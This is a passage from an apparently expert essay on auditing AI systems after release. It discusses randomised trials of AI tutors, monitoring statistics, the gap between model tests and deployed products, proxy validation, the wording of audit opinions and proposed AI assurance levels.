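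Published accounts also differ on whether the pilot had a control group. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The city could have created a control group by randomly assigning half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. Investigators could then have checked the flagged applications and a random sample of the others without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had screened them.

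When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers it had found to be biased. A city can't judge whether such a change is an improvement from an audit that compares the system only with perfect fairness.

### Designs that isolate an effect

Randomly assigning individuals works when one person's treatment doesn't affect another's. In a school it often fails, because a teacher gives the same lesson to the whole class. Researchers then randomise whole classes or sites, which makes the estimate less precise. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. The margin of error on the difference between groups was ±0.23 standard deviations. It would have been about ±0.09 if the students had been independent, but classmates resemble each other and share a teacher.

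In a staged rollout, every site eventually gets the system, in random order. Suppose a health service introduces an assistant in 12 hospitals, three per quarter. In each of the first three quarters, the auditor compares hospitals that have the assistant with those still waiting, in the same months, so that a winter rise in admissions affects both groups. This suits public bodies that don't want to deny anyone a service permanently, and it lets them stop the rollout before a harm reaches every site. However, the comparison ends once the last hospitals join, so it would miss a harm that takes two years to develop.

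When random assignment isn't possible, an auditor can compare changes over time at sites that adopt a system with changes at sites that don't. If waiting times fall from ten days to seven at the adopting sites and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect is a reduction of two days, because one day of the fall also occurred without the system. This estimate assumes that waiting times at both groups of sites would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted the system. The auditor can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but this doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

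The method also makes a randomised trial more precise. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared each class's results with that class's past results, then compared those changes between classes with and without instructor-designed AI tools. The AI classes gained 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers used exams that students couldn't answer with AI, and scores without a grading curve, which can hide a gain by fixing the class average in advance.

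Choosing the groups by hand can make the comparison unreliable. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Use of AI in the classroom doesn't lead to higher grades* (2025) describes an instructor who barred AI in a morning class and allowed it in an afternoon one, partly because afternoon students had tended to do slightly worse. There was no major difference between the two classes' exam results. If the afternoon class would normally have scored lower, AI may have helped it catch up. With only one class in each group, anything else that differed between them that term could also explain the result.

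Dropout can also make the groups in a trial less comparable. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a British trial in which 929 students took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its students, and the group with the AI tutor lost 27.7%. The reported gain of 0.33 standard deviations is accurate only if dropout didn't create differences between the groups that the analysis failed to adjust for.

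### Three trials of AI in teaching

Three randomised trials published in 2026, including the one at 19 universities, all found that AI helped students learn, but by different amounts.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with two students to a device. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test and 1,423 formed the balanced panel. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). Students who started ahead benefited more. From the published slope, a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. The AI classes also got devices, pair work and a set lesson structure, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package, not the tutor alone. Google replaced the underlying model partway through, so the result can't be attributed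 to any one version. Google ran this trial of its own product, although an outside firm wrote and administered the tests.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in remedial mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what earlier research predicts for the same exercises without AI. Students did not use the tutor much. The median student messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

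In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison group also used learning software, though without a conversational AI, in at least some sessions. The trial therefore measures what the whole programme adds to ordinary remedial teaching, and cannot isolate the tutor's effect.

Students left the remedial classes when their scores improved. If the programme worked, the students who benefited most would leave, and comparing only those who stayed would make it look ineffective. Oreopoulos and Low kept students in the sample even after they left. When the researchers tried excluding those who had left, the remaining students in the AI group had starting scores 0.09 standard deviations below the control group's, twice the gap in the full sample.

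They also estimate a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, picks this as the figure to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That effect is worth estimating, but it differs from the effect of a district assigning students to the programme, because some of them will leave it.

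Students' age doesn't explain why the gain in Tennessee was so much smaller, because the students in Sierra Leone were in similar grades to those in Tennessee and their gain of 0.26 was close to the 0.32 at the 19 universities. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the intervals for both larger gains include one as small as Tennessee's.

Averaging the three results would be a mistake because the trials differed too much. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas students in Tennessee had to seek the tutor's help themselves. The outcomes were an independent test, a district test and university exams, most of them proctored. The standard deviations also differ. Oreopoulos and Low measured theirs across all students in the schools, who probably vary more than the remedial students do, so the same improvement looks smaller than it would if measured against the remedial group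 alone. A school that wants to know what a tutor will do for its own pupils should look for a trial with similar teaching, a similar alternative to the tutor and a similar test, or randomise a few of its own classes.

### Monitoring after release

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating an audit after release as a statistical problem. The auditor states a constraint, such as a maximum error rate, and keeps estimating the risk that the system is violating it. The paper adopts six categories of monitoring from NIST: whether the system still performs its function, whether the infrastructure works, how people use the system, whether it is safe and secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has.

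Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests once a month at the 5% level, with fresh data each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. A stricter monthly threshold of about 0.4% lowers the yearly chance to 5%, but the auditor will notice real changes later.

Logs show what a system did but often not whether it was right. Auditors can find out by following up a random sample of users, as with the symptom checker, if the sample includes people for whom nothing seemed to go wrong. The overall error rate can also rise because more customers start asking hard questions, even if the system is as good as it was on each kind of question, so the auditor should track the error rate separately for each main use.

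Incident reports reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to log, but they rarely come with a denominator, such as the number of conversations. Suppose a company receives 40 complaints about dangerous advice in January and 80 in June. If use tripled in between, the rate of complaints fell by a third. If a newspaper also told readers in May where to complain, the rate of harm might have fallen further, because people may have reported a larger share of it. The denominator also has to fit the harm, so complaints about dangerous medical advice should be divided by the number of medical conversations, not all conversations.

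Most incidents go unreported, but an auditor can roughly estimate the total from two independent sources. Suppose a search of the logs finds 60 incidents, users report 40, and 12 appear in both. The log search found 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 60/0.3 = 200, and the company knows of 88 of them. Serious incidents are easier to find by either route, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

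### What an average rate leaves out

Driverless cars have a better denominator for incident rates than most AI products, because the company knows how far they have driven. But a fleet could have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers even though several of its cars had driven into a closed freeway work zone without hitting anyone.

These incidents are consistent with the 82%, because a car that drives into a closed work zone and hits nobody adds miles to the denominator but no injuries to the count. To measure this fault, an auditor would divide the number of closures the cars wrongly entered by the number they encountered.

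An average can also obscure a bad result on one kind of road. Suppose human drivers had the same rate of injury crashes everywhere. A fleet that had 87.5% fewer such crashes than they do on 96% of its miles, and 50% more on the remaining 4%, would still have 82% fewer overall. A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on freeways therefore needs the freeway figure.

Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, or about three in 250 million, so one more or one fewer would change the comparison a great deal. Mistakes in a fleet also tend to cluster. When one human driver misreads a road closure, others usually don't, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day. A long record of safe miles with earlier software is weak evidence that an update has introduced no new faults.

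### Effects on society at large

To study whether AI changes what a population believes or how its members find work, researchers need to know who was exposed to what. Platforms hold most of that information. Their logs record messages and clicks but not beliefs or later decisions, so researchers also have to survey users and, with the users' consent, link the answers to the logs.

Effects that matter for a country can be tiny for each person. If a chatbot shifted an opinion by a tenth of a percentage point among 200 million adults, 200,000 people would change their minds. If half the population held that opinion, an experiment would need about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, so only a large platform could run it.

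Working with a platform has its own difficulties. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly switch some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one around the 2020 American election. After three months, they found no significant effect on political polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election, so the control group wasn't seeing the usual feed for the whole study.

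Trials that randomly assign individuals also miss effects that pass between people. If a chatbot persuades someone who then persuades a neighbour in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks although the total effect has grown. In hiring, a trial can instead overstate the total effect. An AI tool that gets one applicant onto a shortlist of ten pushes somebody else off, so a trial could find a large benefit for users while the number of people in work stays the same.

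Randomising whole towns or regions captures more of these effects, if most of the influence stays within each region. Researchers can also use differences in access that they didn't create, such as an outage or a launch date that varies between countries. But during an outage people switch to a rival product, so the comparison measures the loss of one product rather than the absence of AI. When nearly everyone has access to several similar systems, there is no unexposed population left for comparison. An auditor can still report that trust in the news fell after chatbots spread, but can't say how much of the fall any one company caused.

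## When evidence from one level supports a claim about another

Measuring a product's effect on its users or on a whole region is slow and expensive, so auditors and developers often test the model and then make a claim about the product. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that this step needs far more support than it usually gets. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

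B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the instructions, memory, search, tools and interface around the model) and C is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. Knowing M doesn't fix B unless S and C stay the same or make no difference.

In their example, two imagined clinical systems use the same model. Deployment A passes each question to the model and returns its first reply. Deployment B makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A patient who asks about a drug interaction gets an immediate answer from A and a set of questions from B. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two systems, because the weights are identical.

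As a hypothetical example, suppose the model is right 98% of the time when it has all the relevant facts. Of 1,000 patients who ask, 200 have a kidney problem that changes the answer, and none of them mentions it. Deployment A gives a wrong answer to all 200 and to 2% of the other 800, which makes 216 errors (21.6%). If deployment B's questions reveal the kidney problem in 180 of the 200 cases, B makes about 40 errors (4%). Now suppose the users are hospital pharmacists who always state the patient's kidney function. Both deployments then have an error rate of 2%, as predicted by the test of the model alone.

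### Two studies of the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks for eight properties that matter when people use a system. The coders gave 0 if the benchmark ignored a property, 1 if it covered the property partly and 2 if it measured it explicitly. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. No benchmark measured whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench scored above 0 on whether the user can steer how the model reaches its answer, and it scored 1.

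Taking prompts from real users didn't solve the problem. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two models and vote, scored above zero on four properties. Arena-Hard, which reuses prompts from Chatbot Arena without the surrounding conversation, scored above zero on only one.

The second study tested whether scaffolding changes a model's behaviour. The researchers gave three models 15 prompts about medicine, law and technology under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the prompts left out something important. Two raters who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored each reply from 0 to 2. The table shows the average scores for how well the replies to those 12 prompts helped the user check them.

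| Model | Plain chatbot | Asks for missing details | Proposes a plan first | Told to support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to support checking raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 prompts and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama scored lower with the instruction, though this could be due to chance.

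### How far the studies carry the claim

Claude's same weights scored 0.42 and 2.00, and one clear example like this is enough to show that weights alone don't determine how a product behaves. The evidence that scaffolding works on some models but not others is weaker. Each average comes from 12 replies, so the test could have missed a gain of about half a point for GPT-4o, though not one as large as Claude's. The raters also met after a first round to settle their disagreements, then rescored the same transcripts, which makes their high agreement less impressive.

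It is hard to see why GPT-4o would never follow the instruction in the blinded test, since the paper illustrates that instruction with a GPT-4o reply that states its confidence, lists its assumptions and suggests ways to check them, and gives the reply a score of 2. An auditor who got such a result should confirm that the instruction had reached the model before concluding anything about the model.

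Neither study involved real users or varied the context. The raters judged whether a reply offered ways to check it, which doesn't show whether anybody would have used them. The coding of the benchmarks shows what they score, but a test can predict something it doesn't measure. The researchers also chose the benchmarks themselves, and three of the eight properties come from their earlier work.

I therefore think the title claims too much if "inferred" includes ordinary statistical inference. A model test can't determine B exactly, but it may narrow its range. If a product's error rate stays between 1% and 3% across all the scaffolding and users it is likely to have, a model test can support the claim that the rate is below 5%. The auditor needs to find out how much the behaviour varies, which can be done by running the same test with several realistic sets of instructions and kinds of user.

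### Joining two sound results

An auditor may try to draw a conclusion about a product by combining a model test with a separate study of how people handle the model's output. Reynolds (2026) shows in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the combined conclusion can be wrong even when both studies are sound. Before combining them, the auditor should check that the conclusion of the first study matches the starting point of the second in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

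Reynolds gives an example from legal work in which two accurate results don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. If the search misses a decisive case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos could still be seriously wrong, because neither study measured how often cases were missing.

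Sellers of legal research tools made a mistake of this kind when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on the grounds that the products searched trusted databases. A preregistered evaluation that Reynolds cites found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

Developers can also make it impossible to connect evidence from different levels by publishing only averages. In one dataset, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, this typically changed the average score by 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions moved by 6.8 points, some up and some down. An auditor whose client mainly asks the kinds of question on which scores fell would need the results for each question.

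### When a missing ability rules out a harm

Some claims about a product follow from a test of the model. If a harm requires an ability that the model lacks, the model can't supply that ability to anyone who uses the product. This inability argument covers users and situations nobody has tested, but it depends on three conditions.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability supports the claim that a system won't lead to a harm only if the harm requires that ability. A model that can't write working attack code may still help an attacker who can write it but doesn't know which systems are vulnerable. The auditor should therefore list the ways the harm could happen, including those where the user or another tool supplies what the model lacks.

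The tester must also have tried hard enough to bring the ability out. With plain instructions, Claude rarely helped users check its replies, and a careless tester might have concluded that it couldn't. Its score rose almost fivefold once the scaffolding changed. That result contradicts Vishwarupe and colleagues' own claim, made in an appendix, that evidence from one level gives "only an upper bound" for the levels above. An argument that a system can't do something needs an upper bound, but a test gives one only if its scaffolding is at least as good as anything the product's users will have.

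If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 2% of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. So when an attacker can easily retry and recognise a success, a score of 2% is poor evidence that the model can't do the task. If someone could steal the weights, or the company plans to publish them, the tester should also try fine-tuning the model, because this can bring back suppressed abilities.

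Finally, a conclusion that rests on something the system lacks holds only until a later addition supplies it. A chatbot with no access to bank accounts can't transfer a customer's money until the company connects it to a payment system. The auditor should list the tools included in the test and state that the conclusion no longer applies once the company adds others.

Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability doesn't show that it will cause much harm, because filters may block its use or users may be unable to turn the model's advice into action. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, couldn't show that capable models helped anyone complete the work.

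### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Waiting for strokes takes years, for example, so a trial may measure blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate because drugs that lower it have repeatedly prevented strokes. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack looked like an equally good surrogate for death, since patients who had them were more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, patients who took either of two drugs that suppressed these heartbeats died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. A surrogate can therefore predict the outcome among untreated patients without reliably showing how a treatment will affect it.

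The same can happen when auditors use an intermediate result to predict a final one. Let B now stand for a system's benchmark score, D for whether its draft has a fault, and Z for whether the memo still has a fault after a lawyer's review. Reynolds writes the prediction as

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A study of lawyers' reviews usually gives only P(Z | D), the chance of a final fault for a given kind of draft, averaged over systems. The auditor can safely use that figure if the benchmark score adds no information about the final memo once the state of the draft is known.

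A benchmark can rank systems correctly on their drafts but wrongly on the final memos if reviewers catch some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts from a high-scoring system contain a fault, as do 30 of 100 from a low-scoring one. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 faults, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts one faulty memo from the high scorer and three from the low scorer. But suppose the high scorer's faults are missing cases, of which reviewers catch six in ten, while the low scorer's are invented citations, which they always catch. The high scorer then produces four faulty memos and the low scorer none.

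To validate a proxy, the auditor needs results for several systems on both the proxy and the outcome. A law firm that tests one product can measure that product's faults, but it can't learn whether benchmark scores predict them, because it has only one score. Even with ten systems the estimate is rough, since a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. In the Oxford medical trial, neither exam questions nor simulated patients were good predictors of how well people would do when using the assistants.

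Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a stricter test. A benchmark is sufficient for a decision only if all candidates with the same result call for the same decision. They applied this test to chemicals, using seven laboratory tests to predict the result of an eighth. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% contained both positives and negatives on the eighth. The best decision rule based on the seven tests still made 85% as many errors as predicting the most common result for every compound.

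The strict test is useful for exposing a proxy that adds almost nothing, as it does here. But it would be too demanding to require in most audits, because a single exception among thousands of similar cases makes a proxy fail. An auditor can accept an imperfect proxy if its error rate is known and tolerable for the decision.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

Auditors can also trace a failure in use back to its cause by changing the model, the scaffolding or the context while keeping the other two fixed. Figures like Oxford's for GPT-4o can help them decide which to change first. The model identified a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario on its own, and in 65.7% when in conversation with users. Users identified one in under 34.5% of their final answers.

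The same model scored 29 points lower in conversations than when given the full scenario for the same illnesses, so the auditor should look at what users told it. In nine of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, across all three models, the user never supplied some of the symptoms. That is 30%, close to the size of the drop, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The auditor could check whether these omissions explain the drop by adding the missing facts to users' real messages and sending them again. If the model then named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, the auditor should next test scaffolding that asks for those facts.

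If the rate stayed low, the auditor should examine how the model handles an ordinary conversation. The transcripts suggest some problems to investigate. In two of them, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on one term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The success rate fell by at least another 31 percentage points between the conversation and the user's answer. At most 53% of the conversations with a correct suggestion can have led to a correct answer. Part of the drop may come from how the trial scored the lists, not from users' judgement. Users listed only about 60% as many conditions as the assistants had suggested, so choosing at random among the suggestions would lower the share of lists with a correct condition from 65.7% to about 40%. Shorter lists could therefore explain most of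 the drop. The auditor should first score lists of equal length, and then randomly assign users to versions of the assistant that do or don't end with one clear recommendation.

In the control group, where people used their normal sources, 47% of answers included a relevant condition, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. GPT-4o's users would have to gain more than 12 percentage points just to match that.

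A claim about choosing the right care needs its own chain of evidence. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, while its users did so in fewer than 44.2%. Even if users reported every symptom and followed every recommendation, about a third of their choices would be wrong, so the auditor should examine the model as well as the conversation.

Tracing the cause of a failure depends on records that somebody decided to keep beforehand. At the Barcelona job agency, for example, nobody had logged the analysts' search terms. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, argues that companies should treat the means of measurement as part of the AI system. If companies don't design the measurement around the questions they will need to answer, they may be unable to answer some of them after release.

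### The case for relying on model tests

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, say that model tests with fixed questions and single answers produce results that are easy to compare, combine and repeat. They see no reason to replace such tests when the question contains all the necessary information and nothing the model does affects what comes next. Translating a sentence meets these conditions, unlike booking a trip on a website, where the model's actions affect what comes next.

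Trials with people are also slow. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and had to replace 98 participants because a technical fault kept the models from replying. By the time it published in February 2026, the companies had released newer models. An auditor can rerun a model test on a new version the same day, and can test for dangerous advice before the public sees it.

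Critics of interactive tests object that these tests don't separate the model from the product. Every company adds its own instructions, search and interface, so a good result may reflect those additions and reveal little about how two models compare. This is a reasonable objection to using the tests to compare models, but not to using them to support claims about a product, because customers receive the model and the additions together. Xuan and colleagues add that small changes in tools, retries or starting conditions can make two results incomparable even when both are reported under the same benchmark name.

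Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that testers can give every model the same scaffolding, but in their own results the ranking depended on which scaffolding was used. Llama supported checking much better than Claude with plain instructions (1.25 against 0.42), while Claude was far ahead when the models were instructed to support checking (2.00 against 0.50). A fairer comparison would report the ranking under several kinds of scaffolding, including the one each developer recommends.

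Another objection is that companies already measure their products through clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks, but those figures only show whether a product meets the company's goals. A medical assistant could keep its users coming back while leaving them unable to tell good advice from bad.

### Proposals for matching evidence to claims

Several groups have proposed ways to keep developers from claiming more than their evidence supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to publish a six-line profile with each claim, listing the level of the claim, the evidence about the model and about interaction, the scaffolding, the context, and the combinations of these that the evidence covers. Developers may enter "not measured". Readers can then see when a company has made a claim about a product but measured only the model.

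Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, assign each kind of evidence in recruitment a ceiling, the strongest claim it can support. Accuracy on pairs of candidates and jobs supports a claim about those pairs, but doesn't show that a search finds all the suitable candidates. A good ranked list doesn't show that the facts behind it are true. A claim about better hiring needs evidence of outcomes. The ceilings are quick to apply, but they wouldn't reveal that two studies at neighbouring levels used different populations. Reynolds's comparison of five fields would reveal this, but it takes more work for every join between levels.

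The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to collect new evidence rather than label existing evidence. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes its three layers of knowledge. Abstract knowledge comes from benchmarks and shows what a model can do in principle. Contextual knowledge comes from pilots, user research and incident reports in particular settings. Systematic knowledge comes from following many sites over time, and can show whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and who bears the burden. In one workplace study the paper cites, benchmarks might have led an employer to expect productivity gains, but researchers observed employees juggling more tasks and working in a more fragmented way.

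FRAME proposes giving the same scenarios to large panels of people and to scripted chatbot sessions, then scoring both with the same criteria. The difference in scores would estimate how much real users change the result, which an auditor needs to know to judge a model test. The paper reports no results. Panel members working through invented scenarios also aren't doing their own jobs, so I would class most of this evidence as interaction-level, even though FRAME aims to build systematic knowledge from it. Sponsors help design the scenarios and may prefer ones in which their products do well.

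### Choosing levels on a limited budget

An auditor who can't afford to test at every level should start with the cheapest test that could settle the claim. For example, if an assistant has to pass at all three levels and the model test allows it to miss at most 3% of emergencies, an assistant that misses 10% has already failed, and a user trial would not change the verdict.

When the cheap test can't settle the claim, the value of a better one depends on how much a wrong decision would cost. In an example from materials science, Mansouri and Arai found that direct measurement was worthwhile if it cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. The same reasoning applies to a product launch. Suppose model tests lead to the wrong decision 20% of the time and a user trial would reduce that to 5%. If a wrong decision costs £1 million, the trial is worth up to £150,000. The user trial for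 the earlier health assistant needs about 1,480 participants, and paying them at the Oxford rate would cost only about £3,300.

| Claim | Spend first on | Add if money remains | Leave out of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a dangerous task | Strong elicitation, with the best available tools and many attempts | Fine-tuning, and a second team of testers | Any product with tools the test didn't include |
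| At most 2% of the product's answers are false | The finished product, on a random sample of customers' questions | Whole conversations | Whether people believe the answers or act on them |
| A new version is no worse for users | Both versions in the current product, on the same logged questions | Random assignment of live users to the two versions | Effects on users, if only the logged questions were tested |
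| People decide better with the product | A user trial, after a cheap model test to screen out clear failures | A second version of the product, to find out what helps | Effects on people who resemble none of the participants |
| A process treats groups of people alike | Records of every stage, broken down by group | Matched profiles that differ in one feature | That the model caused any gap in the records |
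| A known failure has a particular cause | Logs, and replays that change one part at a time | A test of the repair in real use | How common the failure is |

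## Grading the evidence and writing the audit opinion

After testing, the auditor has to write down which conclusions the results support. Many readers will look only for the verdict, and a bare "pass" on the vaccine chatbot could mislead a clinic that buys a different version a year later.

### What an opinion has to state

An opinion needs eight parts, shown here for the vaccine chatbot with invented figures.

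| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot answers the public's questions about vaccines reliably |
| Criteria | Medical reviewers judge at most 2% of answers false; the auditor registered this limit before testing |
| Scope | The September version, with its search tool and filters on, and all vaccine questions that customers asked that month |
| Access | Customer accounts, operating logs and hidden instructions; the company refused to show its own earlier tests |
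| Evidence | Reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen answers and judged 39 false, or 1.3% (95% interval 1.0% to 1.8%) |
| Confidence | High for the overall rate; no opinion on whether people act on the answers |
| Exceptions | Six of the 150 answers in languages other than English were false, or 4% (interval 1.8% to 8.5%), so the chatbot may well miss the limit for those users |
| Expiry | The opinion lapses if the company changes the model, the instructions or the search source, and after 12 months in any case |

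An accurate opinion can mislead if readers take its scope to be wider than it is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an auditor may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one, such as a preview built for a partner or an internal tool with broader permissions. An auditor may also find the public service well protected while the company stores the model's weights carelessly, and a thief could run stolen weights without the service's filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company. A clinic buying one chatbot needs a narrower audit, but the opinion should still name the systems the auditor didn't examine.

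They also want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Governance changes slowly enough to review once or twice a year, but a new release or a serious incident calls for an immediate review. A company can also try to extend an assessment to future models. Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report that its conclusions applied to those within a specified scope, according to METR (2025). This saves work, provided someone checks that each new model falls within the scope.

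An auditor can report dates and redactions in a few lines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four AI companies, gives its assessment window at the top. It then says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### What financial auditing can lend

Accountants offer two main levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor words the conclusion positively, stating that in their opinion the accounts are fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

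Readers can easily take the negative form to mean more than it does. Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are false, twice the permitted rate. An auditor who reads 60 answers has about a 9% chance of seeing no false ones. If that happened, the auditor could truthfully report that nothing had come to light.

A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Financial auditors often start with a threshold such as 5% of pre-tax profit and set a lower one for sensitive items. Someone auditing an AI system must also decide which errors are material.

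Errors in accounts are all measured in money, so two errors of £50,000 can add up to a material one, but harms from AI have no common unit. A wrong date for a vaccine's approval and advice to ignore a severe allergic reaction each count as one false answer, though only the second could kill somebody. The auditor therefore needs a separate limit for dangerous answers. If that limit is 0.1%, the rule of three means the chatbot would pass only if none of the 3,000 answers in the example contained a dangerous error.

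Financial auditors also have standard ways to report problems. A qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion rejects them, which requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. If auditors can't get enough evidence, they issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, in which they decline to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues cite the international and American standards on modified opinions as precedent for their view that AI auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, but those standards are milder than that. The milder rule suits AI too, because a company may refuse access to protect trade secrets, and a public disclaimer is already embarrassing.

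Two differences limit the comparison with financial auditing. Accounts describe a year that has ended, while buyers of an AI system want to know how it will behave next month. Accountants also work to detailed standards for what accounts should contain, and AI auditors mostly have no equivalent.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

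| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Heavy | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | Moderate: the auditor checks samples and assumes they are representative | Early to mid-2026 |
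| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine anything | Low, but the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Almost none | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't show whether staff follow those documents in practice. Brundage and colleagues call this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Their sample conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular ability.

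At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that customers receive the same model that is being audited. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but a company could still conceal an entire training run. The auditor can now give a positive conclusion, for example that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues set this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

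At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any of the company's activities. The auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen and tracks how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret project would show up as computing power unaccounted for. A very sceptical reader still couldn't rely on the result when the stakes are very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

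AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company or country determined to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect sites unannounced and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

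The levels describe the work that goes into an audit, but nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion. Exercises with planted faults could provide those error rates. Some audits also don't fit the scale. An auditor may read a company's confidential safety argument in full without testing the model, which exceeds AAL-1 in document access but falls short of it in testing. So the opinion should state what access the auditor had and how many hours the audit took, as well as the level.

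### Safety cases and accumulating doubt

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for systems whose failure could kill people. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly, so a reader can see which step is weakest.

The example below uses the claim that offering the health assistant does not delay emergency treatment. Its figures for doubt are illustrative, and each is the auditor's estimate of the chance that a step is false.

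| Step | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises emergencies from a full description | Test on 1,000 emergency cases | 2% |
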